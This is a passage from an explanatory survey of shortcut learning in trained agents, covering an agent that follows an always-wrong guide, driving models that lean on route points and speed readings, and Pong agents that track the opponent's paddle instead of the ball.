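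Dropout worked as the researchers hoped. They compared agents trained with and without it, using ten random seeds for each. The agents without dropout earned more early on because they could always rely on the bot, but they ended up with lower cultural-transmission scores. In a separate test, the bot left for good after 900 steps. An agent trained without dropout could not continue. The best agent, trained with dropout, kept solving the task for the next 900 steps and performed well for several more stretches of that length, although no training episode had exceeded 1,800 steps. It could also learn from a recording of a human player.

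### A guide that was always wrong

Shah and colleagues replaced this best agent's expert with an *anti-expert*, a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The worlds were 32 metres across and had five spheres, and the bot stayed visible throughout. Over 100 episodes, the agent kept following the anti-expert and scored far worse than a random policy. It would also have scored higher by doing nothing, since idle or random behaviour usually ends with a total of 0 or 1.

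The agent still found its way around the obstacles, so its skills were intact. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck in one place, which they count as a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues had built their games to produce the wrong goal, but nobody had built this task to do so. Shah and colleagues say the failure came out of earlier work.

The agent was also receiving its own negative rewards, which quickly reveal the correct order when there are five spheres. Suppose the correct loop is A, B, C, D, E, and the anti-expert leads the agent from A to C, then to E, then to B, with a penalty each time. C cannot be next to A or E, so its neighbours must be B and D. E cannot be next to C or B, so its neighbours must be A and D. Only the correct loop fits. A perfect reasoner could therefore work out the whole order from three penalties, even if the guide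 never made a correct move.

In the intended behaviour that Shah and colleagues describe, the agent follows the anti-expert to the first two spheres, notices the penalty at the second, and then starts exploring to find the correct order on its own.

### Why hiding the guide did not reveal the problem

Dropout removes the bot halfway through an episode, after it has already shown the agent the correct order. The agent still remembers that order, so for the rest of the episode an agent whose goal is to repeat the bot's route does exactly the same as one whose goal is to visit the spheres in the rewarded order.

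Removing the bot from the start does not show which of the two goals the agent learned either. The best agent failed alone, but it would have failed with either goal if it had never learned to find the order for itself.

Another of the original tests checked which of the two correct directions the agent took around each loop. Over 1,000 trials, every correct loop the agent completed went in the same direction as the bot's. This is good evidence that the agent got its information from the bot. But both directions earned the same reward, so the test could not show whether the agent would give up the bot's route for a better one.

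To tell whether the agent learned to find the correct route or just to follow the bot, researchers need to see what it does when the bot is wrong. Bhoopchand and colleagues tried this on a small scale. In one episode, the bot took a wrong route and then left, and the agent kept repeating that route alone. In another, the bot followed the correct order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one, and the agent switched with it. The researchers reported this as a safety problem. They found it unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training.

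### A wrong goal or too much trust?

Even if that explanation is right, the agent may have been pursuing the rewarded order all along and using the bot as evidence of what that order was, much as the checker in the corridor used the arrow. Trusting the bot was sensible because it had been right throughout training.

This explains why the agent started following the anti-expert, but it does not explain well why the agent never stopped. Suppose an agent starts with the belief that there is a one-in-a-million chance its guide is bad, and that a penalty is 100 times more likely with a bad guide than with a good one. After three penalties, the odds are about even. After five, they are about 10,000 to 1 that the guide is bad. An expert bot enters about two dozen spheres in an episode on flat ground of this size, so an agent that follows an anti-expert at a similar pace has many chances to revise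 that belief.

The exception is an agent that assigns zero probability to its guide being bad, because no number of penalties can then reduce its trust. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) describes a similar failure in a mathematical model of a learner that assumes its expert's examples always reflect the best choice. Such a learner can go badly wrong if the expert is imperfect, and worse if the expert is trying to mislead it. The DeepMind agent may have been in the same position, since its training gave it no reason to prepare for a bad guide. But trust that no evidence can change produces the same behaviour as a goal of following the guide, so behavioural tests cannot distinguish the two.

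The episode in which the bot changed its route is further evidence against the charitable reading. By then the agent had been earning rewards from the correct order for 900 steps, and other tests had shown that it could remember such an order. It still switched to a route on which it lost a point at every sphere. An agent that follows its partner would be expected to do this, although this is only one episode.

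The agent may also have had no alternative to following the guide, because it had never learned to find an order by itself. By Shah and colleagues' definition, the failure would then be a failure of goals only if quick tuning could teach the agent that skill. The fourth phase of training shows that the same kind of network can learn to experiment in a small, simple world, but Shah and colleagues do not report whether a little tuning would have been enough to teach the best agent to do so in a large one.

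Even so, a lack of skill does not explain the agent's very low score. It could have stopped losing points without knowing the order by standing still, and the agents trained without a guide had learned to avoid the spheres.

The agent's internal activity is only weak evidence of what it learned. Bhoopchand and colleagues found one neuron that was active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not it had earned a reward there, but other neurons may have tracked the reward. On balance, "follow the partner" better describes what the agent learned, because it predicts the behaviour in all of these tests, while the charitable reading works only if the agent trusted its partner regardless of the evidence.

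### Training with unreliable guides

The obvious fix is to include bad guides in training. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose using a variety of guides, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from the agent's. They expect the agent to learn which guides to copy and when to explore alone, but they did not try this.

A wrong guide would lower the agent's score more here than random arrows did in the corridor, because a wrong sphere loses a point. If a share *e* of training episodes had an anti-expert, a pure follower would earn about −*E* in those episodes and about the expert's score, *E*, in the rest, for an average of (1 − 2*e*)*E*. With *e* at 2%, this is 96% of the expert's score. An agent that stood still after the first few penalties would get about 98%, and one that quickly found the correct order would get nearly 100%. Caution would therefore earn more reward, but the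 agent could get about half of the gain just by giving up on the guide. It would gain only the other two percentage points or so by learning the harder skill of exploring.

Shah and colleagues tested more varied training in CoinRun, though without guides. Agents trained with coins spread over just the last fifth of a level learned to go for the coin anywhere in it. But the researchers warn that designers may struggle to anticipate every kind of variety that will matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' regret-based training might help by seeking out episodes with an anti-expert, but they tested it in mazes without partners, and someone would still have to put anti-experts into the pool.

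The closest later attempt, *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024), had a different purpose. The researchers wanted each generation of agents to learn from the previous one and then improve on it, so an agent that copied its guide too faithfully was no use to them. During training, the agents watched an *oracle*, a guide that could see the full state of the environment. The researchers deliberately corrupted some of the oracle's information, so that it sometimes headed purposefully for the wrong thing. They also gradually removed the oracle over each episode of four trials. The agent saw it at every step of the first trial, about two thirds of the steps in the second, a third in the third, and none in the last.

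Cook and colleagues then replaced the oracle with the best agent of the previous generation and measured how much each generation improved. When the task was to guess a hidden sequence of digits, agents trained with very accurate oracles improved less over the generations than those trained with moderately noisy ones. They attribute this to over-reliance on the guide. Agents trained with very noisy oracles also did badly, because they never learned to use a guide.

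The best amount of noise depended on the task. In a small grid world adapted from an earlier version of the sphere task, the most useful guides were more accurate, though still imperfect. This is probably because the agent first has to learn to find the guide and keep up with it, and frequent mistakes by the guide make that harder. Even in the grid world, scores typically dropped slightly in the last trial or two, when the guide was mostly or entirely gone, and the researchers conclude that the agents still relied on it somewhat too much.

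These results support part of the proposal, since agents trained with imperfect guides made better use of their own experience. But Cook and colleagues did not pair their agents with an anti-expert, and an agent can learn to allow for a guide's occasional mistakes without learning how to respond to a guide that is always wrong.

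## Driving models that steered by route points and speed readings

Researchers who train driving software have to give it directions, as a navigation system would, because no camera can show which turning the passenger wants. They usually supply the car's own speed as well. Either input can predict much of what a good driver will do next, even with no view of the road, and several well-known driving models have relied heavily on them. Neither input looks like a hint, because human drivers use both.

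Most of these models learn by *imitation* instead of from reward. They train on recordings of an expert driver, human or simulated, until their output matches what the expert did. The output is usually a series of *waypoints*, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. A separate controller converts these into steering, throttle and braking.

### Points in the middle of the lane

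In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, a route is a list of *target points*, which are map coordinates in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. Earlier models received only a *navigation command*, such as "turn right at the next intersection", which does not include the lane's position.

When a model learns to drive by imitation, a small steering error takes the car to a position the expert was never in, where the model steers slightly worse, and the errors compound. The best CARLA models of 2022 still stayed on routes about 1.5 kilometres long, even though their designers had not trained them to recover from mistakes. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) traced this ability to the target points.

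They trained three versions of TransFuser, a model that combines camera images with laser scans, and tested them in two towns left out of training. One version received target points and the other two received commands. One of the command versions also had recovery training, which used images from a second camera that moved and turned at random, with waypoints adjusted to match. The table gives averages over three training runs.

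| Route information | Recovery training | Average share of route driven | Route deviations per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | No | 56% | 0.86 | 32 |
| Commands | Yes | 54% | 0.99 | 35 |
| Target points | No | 84% | 0.00 | 39 |

A deviation is a wrong turn or a drift of more than 30 metres from the lane. The *driving score* is the share of the route driven, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. The score varied a lot between training runs, so the gap between 32 and 39 is uncertain, but the difference in route following is large.

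The same explanation may apply to LAV, another CARLA model. Its designers reported that a final refinement stage added 50 percentage points to the share of the route the model drove. That stage was the only part of the planner that received target points, and Jaeger and colleagues suspect that the target points caused most of the gain.

### Pushed out of the lane

To find out how the points helped, Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane and looked at the waypoints the models then planned. Both TransFuser and LAV planned a path towards the nearest target point. The expert's path in the training data always ran through the target points, so heading for the next one fit the data. If the point is close, doing this brings the car back to the centre of the lane and removes any built-up steering error. The models appeared to have learned to recover because target points from the map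 corrected their course every 30 metres or so.

The rule fails when the next point is far away and lies beyond a bend, because the straight line to it leaves the road. In night-time scenes in one of the test towns, TransFuser and a third model, TCP, cut the corner and drove into the opposing lane. TransFuser also draws a map of the road around the car as a side task, and the map was quite accurate here. The network therefore had information about where the road went, but its planned path still followed the target point.

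These scenes work as conflict tests, but Jaeger and colleagues present them as examples and do not report how often the models cut corners.

A target point is partly an instruction, like the direction given to the robot in the U-shaped maze, and a car that ignored it would get lost. But the designers wanted the car to follow the road to the point. Driving straight at the point is a proxy for that, and the two behaviors are the same on a straight road.

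### Why the bias survived its first repair

Jaeger and colleagues blamed a step in the middle of the network called *global average pooling*. TransFuser condenses its sensor data into an eight-by-eight grid, in which each cell describes a patch of ground seen from above, and then averages all 64 cells into a single list of numbers. The average may still indicate that there is a bend, but it loses most of the information about where the bend is. The planner therefore receives the target point as exact coordinates but has only a vague summary of the scene to check it against.

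Replacing the averaging with a *transformer decoder* let the planner draw on each cell separately and keep track of its position. The average share of the route driven rose from 84% to 93%. Collisions with fixed objects, which in CARLA stand only outside the lanes, fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre, and then to 0.10 with recovery training. The repaired model also followed a bend that the original had cut.

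*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes all three researchers from the earlier study, started from a later TransFuser that already had this repair and found that the bias remained. When the next point was far away or in an odd place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the model failed to plan a coherent path. When the point was in the next lane, the car swerved towards it regardless of traffic and obstacles. Both failures occurred in clear weather on open roads with little traffic, so poor perception is an unlikely cause.

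Their explanation has two parts. First, a single target point doesn't show how to carry out a manoeuvre with several steps, such as a lane change, and the easiest way to make up for the missing information is to head straight for the point. Second, the point entered the network too late. Most of the planning took place in a decoder with six layers, each 256 numbers wide, and the target point came in only afterwards, in a small final stage with 64 units. There it had little chance to interact with the information from the sensors and tended to outweigh it. That stage adjusted the steering but not the speed, so a car that had left its route could turn sharply towards the next point at a speed chosen for ordinary driving.

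Nguyen and colleagues first removed the final stage and fed in the target point alongside the sensor information. Then they supplied three points (the previous, the current and the next) and switched to each new point earlier. The table gives the driving scores, again averaged over three training runs. All three versions learned from an expert driver that the researchers had already modified to rely less on information the model could not see.

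| Version | Longest6 v2 (routes of about 2 km) | Bench2Drive (routes of about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| One point, added late | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| One point, added early | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three points, added early | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Most of the improvement on the long routes came from adding the point early. Using three points improved results there by less than the variation between training runs, though the gain on the short routes looks real.

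The two accounts are compatible. Averaging the grid may have been one cause of the bias, and the sparse, late route information may have been another, which remained after the averaging was gone. The evidence for the second account is less direct, because a driving score can rise for many reasons and Nguyen and colleagues mention only as a general observation that the new model was less sensitive to the exact position of the target point. Moving the points by set distances and measuring how far the planned path moved with them would have tested the second account better.

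Weakening the bias made most kinds of infraction less frequent, but route deviations increased because a car that had left its route no longer steered abruptly back towards the next point. The shortcut had compensated for the model's inability to return to the route in any other way, which it had never learned because its training data contained only driving on the route.

A model can do well without target points, at least over short distances. In a comparison in *MAPLE* (2026), HiP-AD, which receives only commands, scores 86.8 on Bench2Drive, while SimLingo, which receives target points, scores 85.1. But on the two-kilometre routes, Nguyen and colleagues report a score of 7 for HiP-AD and 22 for SimLingo. This is weak evidence that the points mainly prevent errors from building up, because the two models also differ in other ways, including their training data.

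### Scoring against a recording

All of these tests are *closed-loop*, meaning that the model's actions determine what it sees next. In an *open-loop* test, the model is shown a moment from a recording of real driving and produces a plan that is never carried out. The plan is scored on how closely it matches what the human driver did. Open-loop testing takes few resources and uses real images, but it cannot show whether errors would accumulate or how other drivers would react. It also penalizes a model for passing an obstacle safely on the left if the human passed on the right.

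For several years, researchers relied on open-loop tests with nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. The main measure was the average distance between the car's planned and recorded positions over the next three seconds. Models such as UniAD and VAD used cameras to detect other vehicles, map the road and predict how traffic would move before planning a path.

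*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested AD-MLP, a network with no camera or laser scanner. It receives only 21 numbers, which describe the car's last four positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for the best version of VAD and 1.03 for UniAD. Its plans led to collisions slightly more often than VAD's, in 0.19% of cases against 0.14%, a difference of only two or three cases in 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their model "an impractical toy" and present the result as a criticism of the benchmark.

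Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that the past path came from a human driver and so might leak part of the answer. They removed it and kept the command and the *ego status*, which is the car's speed, acceleration and heading. The resulting network, Ego-MLP, still had an error of only 0.35 metres.

They also retrained UniAD and VAD with and without the ego status. UniAD's error was 0.46 metres when its planner received these readings and 1.03 metres when no part of the model did. For VAD, the figures were 0.37 and 1.25. A rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed had an error of 0.83 metres, lower than that of either system when it had to rely on its cameras.

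### How a speed reading gives the answer away

According to Li and colleagues, 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and keeps a constant speed, its position three seconds later can be predicted without a camera: 30 metres further on. Acceleration readings make the same kind of prediction possible when a car is changing speed. If the same car is braking at 2 metres per second squared, it will cover 30 − ½ × 2 × 3² = 21 metres in those three seconds.

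In the second case, the reading also reflects what a human driver saw. The driver has already noticed a red light or a pedestrian and started braking, so the model only has to continue the manoeuvre.

Zhai and colleagues measured how much each input contributed. With only the past path, AD-MLP's error was 0.97 metres. The error fell to 0.49 when they added acceleration, to 0.35 when they added speed, and to 0.29 when they added the command.

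The command was a cruder leak, because it roughly described the correct output. Researchers had computed it from the recording, setting it to "turn left" whenever the human driver ended up more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds. The command improved the average only a little, probably because turns are rare in nuScenes.

None of this helps much when the model is driving, because the speed reading then reflects the model's own earlier decisions. If it has failed to brake for a red light, the reading shows a car that is not braking, and a model that has learned to continue the current motion will drive through the light.

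### Blank cameras and false speeds

Full driving systems receive both camera images and speed readings, so Li and colleagues tested which of the two VAD relied on more. When they blanked every camera image, VAD's scores for detecting objects and mapping the road fell to zero. But its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, and the share of plans with a collision from 0.33% to 0.54%. When they kept the camera images and halved the speed reading, the planning error rose to 3.19 metres.

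In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with their own reimplementation of VAD. Setting the speed reading to zero raised the model's error from 0.61 to 5.54 metres.

This figure is much weaker evidence of a shortcut than the blank-camera result, in which the model planned almost as well without a view of the road as with one. A good planner should use the car's speed. If it were told that a moving car was standing still, it would plan to pull away gently and end up many metres short of where the car really went. The model could have detected the error from its camera images of the previous two seconds, which show the road going past. But the speed reading had always been right in training, so the model had no reason to learn to check it.

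Tang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by changing the network. Their model, AdaptiveAD, has one branch that analyses the scene without the ego status and another that plans with it, and a final stage combines the two. The model still depends heavily on the speed reading. Its error rises from 0.47 metres with a correct reading to 4.08 metres with a reading of zero, an increase of nearly 770%, though the latter error is about a quarter less than VAD's. The change helped more with an absurd reading of 100 metres per second, where AdaptiveAD's error was 5.06 metres and VAD's was 14.93. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, zeroing the speed cut VAD's driving score from 44.4 to 14.6 and AdaptiveAD's from 49.5 to 19.9.

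The way a model trains may matter more than where the speed reading enters it. *DriveMLP* (2026) compares planners with and without information about the car's own state on the nuPlan benchmark. In planners trained by imitation, the information lowered a transformer's score from 61.3 to 54.8 and a smaller network's score from 54.9 to 53.6. When the smaller network was trained by reinforcement learning in a closed loop, the same information raised its score from 78.8 to 90.4. A likely reason is that a model that drives during training is also trained on the results of its own mistakes, including crashes that happen when it keeps doing what it was already doing. Recordings of competent driving contain no such crashes.

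### What the benchmarks changed

In one response, Li and colleagues measured how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road, as well as how far it was from the recorded path. Ego-MLP's paths crossed the edge in 2.9% of cases, compared with 1.6% for UniAD with the same readings and 8.6% for the rule of driving straight ahead. This measure has a loophole too, because a car that barely moves seldom reaches the edge of the road. VAD's rate fell from 2.5% to 1.2% when its speed reading was zero.

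*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a newer benchmark that made larger changes. It took the command from a map of the lanes instead of the driver's future path. It also excluded easy scenes, in which a car could score above 80% just by keeping its speed and direction. Driving that way scored 79% on the full collection but only 22% on the remaining scenes, while human drivers scored 95%.

NAVSIM also has a different scoring method. The model still plans only once, from a real recording, but a simulator then carries out the plan for four seconds while the other traffic moves as it did in the recording. The score for each scene is

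*NC* × *DAC* × (5*EP* + 5*TTC* + 2*C*)/12.

*NC* is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and *DAC* is 0 if it leaves the drivable area, so either mistake makes the whole score 0. The rest of the score is a weighted average of progress (*EP*), safe distance from other traffic (*TTC*) and comfort (*C*).

This score predicts actual driving much better than the distance from a recording does. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for models that had taken both kinds of test. Among seven models, the distance measure had no significant correlation with the closed-loop driving score. UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-worst driving score. Among eight models, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the driving score was 0.90, although a cautious model that ranked third on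 NAVSIM ranked fifth on the driving score.

But a model can do well on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, took a leading camera-based planner and replaced its view of the current scene with stored information from earlier drives past the same place. This could show where the road and the crossings were, but not which cars were there now or whether the light was red. The planner scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with its cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored information.

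Part of the explanation is that the planner drove more cautiously, which the scoring formula penalizes only lightly. Its progress score fell from 90 to 86, which lowered the overall score by less than two points. The speed reading also still gave the planner hints. Löwens and colleagues looked at cases where the planner stopped at a red light it could not see, and in most of them the car was already braking when the scene began. Because the test lasted only four seconds, the planner just had to finish stopping.

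The more thorough response is to let the model drive. Bench2Drive, which uses CARLA, has 220 short routes, each with one difficult situation, such as a car cutting in. *DriveMamba* (2026) reports that AD-MLP, which had beaten full systems on nuScenes, gets a driving score of 18 on Bench2Drive and completes none of the routes successfully. On another closed-loop benchmark, from *DriveE2E* (2025), AD-MLP succeeded in 1% of tests and UniAD in 47%. Löwens and colleagues' planner also lost far more of its score on Bench2Drive than on NAVSIM. A survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends treating open-loop scores only as auxiliary evidence.

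Bench2Drive has limits too. Its routes are only about 150 metres long, and models may train in the same towns where they are tested, as *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out.

### A controller that steered for the model

Bench2Drive detects models that rely on their speed reading, but it has been much less effective at detecting reliance on target points. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the benchmark's own software was following the points for the models.

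UniAD and VAD produce waypoints, which Bench2Drive's default controller turns into steering. The controller also calculates the angle to the next target point. That angle replaces the angle to the model's waypoints when it is smaller, or when the car is far enough off course. This was meant to smooth out small wobbles and help with sudden turns, but in some scenarios the controller overrode the model in more than half of all frames. It could hide a model's steering errors and could also cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

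The researchers tested the effect on a standard subset of ten routes. They also built a baseline that ignores every sensor, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers toward the next target point.

| System | Default controller | Model does its own steering | Own steering, with target points spaced as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-following baseline | 48.6 | – | – |
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
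| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |

With the default controller, VAD and UniAD, two of the best-known models in the field, scored less than five points higher than a car that could not see. Without that controller, VAD still steered for itself, but UniAD's score dropped by 34 points and its success rate fell from 30% to zero. The test used only ten routes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance.

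The last column shows the results after another mismatch was corrected. The target point was typically 5 metres ahead of the car in training, but in the test it was typically 65 metres ahead for UniAD and 17 for VAD. Both models improved when Aghajanzadeh and colleagues moved the points closer. They recommend that the controller never replace a model's steering, and that anyone who has published a score with the default controller report the corrected score beside it.

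## Pong agents that watched the opponent instead of the ball

The driving models relied on inputs their designers had chosen to supply, whereas the hint in Pong was part of the game itself. Pong is a video version of table tennis in which two paddles move up and down on opposite sides of the screen and hit a ball back and forth. The first player to 21 points wins, so the final score, points won minus points lost, ranges from −21 to 21. In the Atari 2600 version, a standard test for learning agents, a short script controls the opponent. The agent sees the screen and gets the points as its reward.

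The script moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The paddle's height therefore follows the ball's with a small delay, and an agent can use it to get most of the information it needs to place its own paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) recorded both heights while an agent made random moves for 100,000 frames, and found a correlation of 0.996, where 1 would be perfect.

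A correlation of 0.996 leaves only 0.8% of the variance in the ball's height unexplained (1 − 0.996²). If the ball's height is spread evenly over a range of 156 pixels, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels, so a guess based on the opponent's paddle is typically off by about 45 × √0.008 = 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it can be about 8 pixels off centre and still touch the ball. An agent could therefore return most shots by lining up with its opponent's paddle, though the correlation may be weaker in fast rallies.

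The ball also flickers on the Atari screen, and Delfosse and colleagues suspect that this makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide to the ball's position than the ball itself.

### A readable list of objects

Most Atari agents turn the image into an action through layers of numbers that are hard to interpret. Delfosse and colleagues built agents called SCoBots, which first replace the image with a list of objects. For Pong, the list gives the positions of both paddles and the ball in the current and previous frames, along with properties such as size and colour. The researchers chose these properties by hand, and a program read them from the game's memory.

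A second stage applies formulas, also written by the researchers, to the list to calculate relations such as the vertical distance between two objects. The policy receives only these quantities. This kind of design is called a *concept bottleneck* because all information has to pass through concepts that people can name. After training, the researchers converted the policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons that ends in an action.

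In a skiing game, one such tree sensibly steered right because the skier was more than 15 pixels from the left flag. In Pong, the tree chose its move by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This led the researchers to look more closely at how the opponent moved.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Scores fell to the level of random play for both the SCoBots and ordinary image-based agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Agents trained with DQN, another method, had similar drops. The shortcut was therefore not limited to agents that read a list.

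Because the list was readable, Delfosse and colleagues could simply delete the opponent from it and train new agents. These scored 17.5 on average in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots that could see the opponent and 16.4 for the image-based agents, so the deletion did not lower the score. The new agents could also play when the opponent was hidden, but this was guaranteed because hiding it did not change their input. The score of 17.5 is more informative because it shows that an agent can play well without knowing where its opponent is.

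Deleting a feature works only if someone notices the problem and the agent does not need that feature. The researchers also added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, and report that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either.

### What the importance maps had suggested

An *importance map*, also called a saliency map, marks the parts of an image that affect an agent's decision. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time. If *u* is the list of scores that the policy gives to the possible actions, and *u*′ is the same list after the blur, then the importance of the patch is

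½ ‖*u* − *u*′‖²,

or half the sum of the squared changes. A patch that makes no difference gets a zero.

For the image-based Pong agents, maps of which parts of the image mattered to the agent highlighted the ball and both paddles. The maps did not show what the agent used those parts for. The pattern looked like good play, in which the agent tracks the ball, positions its own paddle and aims past the opponent, but the map would also highlight the opponent's paddle if the agent used it to locate the ball.

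These maps can expose a shortcut when the cue is somewhere a good player wouldn't need to look. Greydanus and colleagues planted pixels at the top of the screen that encoded an expert's preferred action. Agents trained with these hints played indistinguishably from a control group, but the maps clearly highlighted the planted pixels. The researchers also showed 31 students videos of a hint-trained agent and a control agent playing another game, Breakout. The share who correctly picked the control agent as more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% when the videos included the maps. In Pong, by contrast, the cue was an object that a good player might well watch.

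Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers seldom checked their interpretations of saliency maps. Of the 46 claims about agents' behaviour they collected from 11 papers, only three came with further experimental evidence. They also tested a popular claim about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Maps had highlighted a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent was aiming for it. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, the highlighting did not follow the gap, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle. They recommend using maps to suggest explanations, then changing the game to test them.

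### An opponent that stays in view

Hiding the opponent creates a screen that the agent never saw in training, so the agent might have failed because the picture was unfamiliar. Removal tests have this problem in general. A better test for Pong is to keep the opponent visible and change how it moves.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Neuwirth and Riley, 2021) describes agents trained for a Pong exhibit. The agents learned to beat an opponent that always tracked the ball. They did no better than random play against a person, or against an opponent that moved at random whenever the ball was travelling away from it. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position.

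Agents trained against the less predictable opponent from the start never scored more than 15 points in a game. But when the researchers enlarged the ball from 2 pixels to 6, the agent outperformed all their other agents and could compete with a person. This suggests that the ball had been too hard to see, although a bigger ball is also easier to hit.

A new opponent may also play shots the agent has never faced. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change. Their "lazy" opponent stands still while the ball moves towards the agent and tracks the ball normally on its way back. This should make the game slightly easier, since the opponent has less time to reach the next shot. The table gives typical scores for six kinds of agent, all trained on ordinary Pong, and for human volunteers.

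| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random moves | −20.6 | −20.6 |

The performance of five of the six agents collapsed, even though both paddles and the ball were visible. The exception was IMPALA, which trains on games from many copies of the agent at once. Blüml and colleagues suggested several possible reasons but did not isolate the cause.

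The lazy opponent still creates unfamiliar combinations of positions, such as a high ball with a low opponent. Any test that separates the two cues has to do this. But an agent trained only on ordinary Pong can cope with these combinations, since IMPALA did, as did the agents with masked images described below.

The scores don't show whether the agents had the wrong goal or just a poor way of finding the ball. An agent that skilfully lines up with a motionless opponent is trying to stay level with the other paddle, while one that moves indecisively has lost its ability to play. For the SCoBots, the decision tree makes a wrong goal the more likely explanation. For the image-based agents, the distances from their paddles to the opponent's paddle and to the ball would be better evidence than the score.

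### Simplified versions of other games

The lazy opponent comes from HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered Atari games. The researchers make most of the changes by overwriting values in a game's memory while the game runs. Many of the changes make the game easier, so that the researchers can tell whether an agent fails because it learned a shortcut or because it can't cope with a harder task.

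Blüml and colleagues tested agents on about 30 altered versions of 17 games, and every type of agent did worse overall. IMPALA did best among the image-based methods, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of 15 simplified games. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, stopping all the cars reduced DQN's score from 27 crossings to zero, while IMPALA's rose slightly, from 33 to 35.

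For comparison, 128 people each practised one of the 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played its simplified version. Average scores rose in 13 games, and in Freeway they doubled, from 18 crossings to 36. Scores fell slightly in a game about bank robbery and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

The comparison somewhat favors the human volunteers. They always played the altered version last, after more practice, and a sample of the instructions shows that they could read a description of the change. They also started from much lower scores. In Pong, their improvement was within the margin of error, and the agents whose performance collapsed still played about as well as they did. But these differences don't explain why an agent that could cross a busy road failed when the road was empty.

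However, a lower score does not always mean that an agent learned a shortcut. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captured joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. PPO scored 13,525 in the ordinary game and zero when the researchers removed the monkeys and other dangers. Delfosse and colleagues had already traced the punching to the reward, so the agents had at least partly learned to do what earned points.

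Agents that read object lists also failed many of these tests, although they coped well with changes of colour. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%, but an object list does not prevent shortcuts by itself, since the SCoBots in Pong had found their shortcut in one. Deleting the opponent from the list helped because a person had worked out which entry was misleading.

The same research group later rebuilt more than 45 Atari games with rules that are easier to edit (*JAXtari*; Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026). They trained PPO agents on 15 of the games, and performance still generally dropped on altered versions. One of their Pong variants has an opponent that stays visible and moves at random.

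### Masking the picture

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) tests a fix that does not require anyone to identify the misleading feature. The method, OCCAM, finds the objects in each image and blacks out everything else. One version keeps the objects' appearance, another turns each object into a plain white box, a third gives each type of object its own shade, and a fourth puts each type on a separate grid. All four leave the opponent's paddle visible.

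The researchers trained PPO agents on ordinary Pong with each kind of input and then tested them on the altered versions.

| Input | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 21 | −4.4 | – |
| Objects with their appearance | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| White boxes | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| One shade per type | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| One grid per type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| Object list | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

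The agents with masked images could have used the opponent's paddle but mostly did not need it. The agent with the object list lost every point against the lazy opponent, which is the clearest evidence that giving an agent an object list does not stop it from relying on the opponent's paddle.

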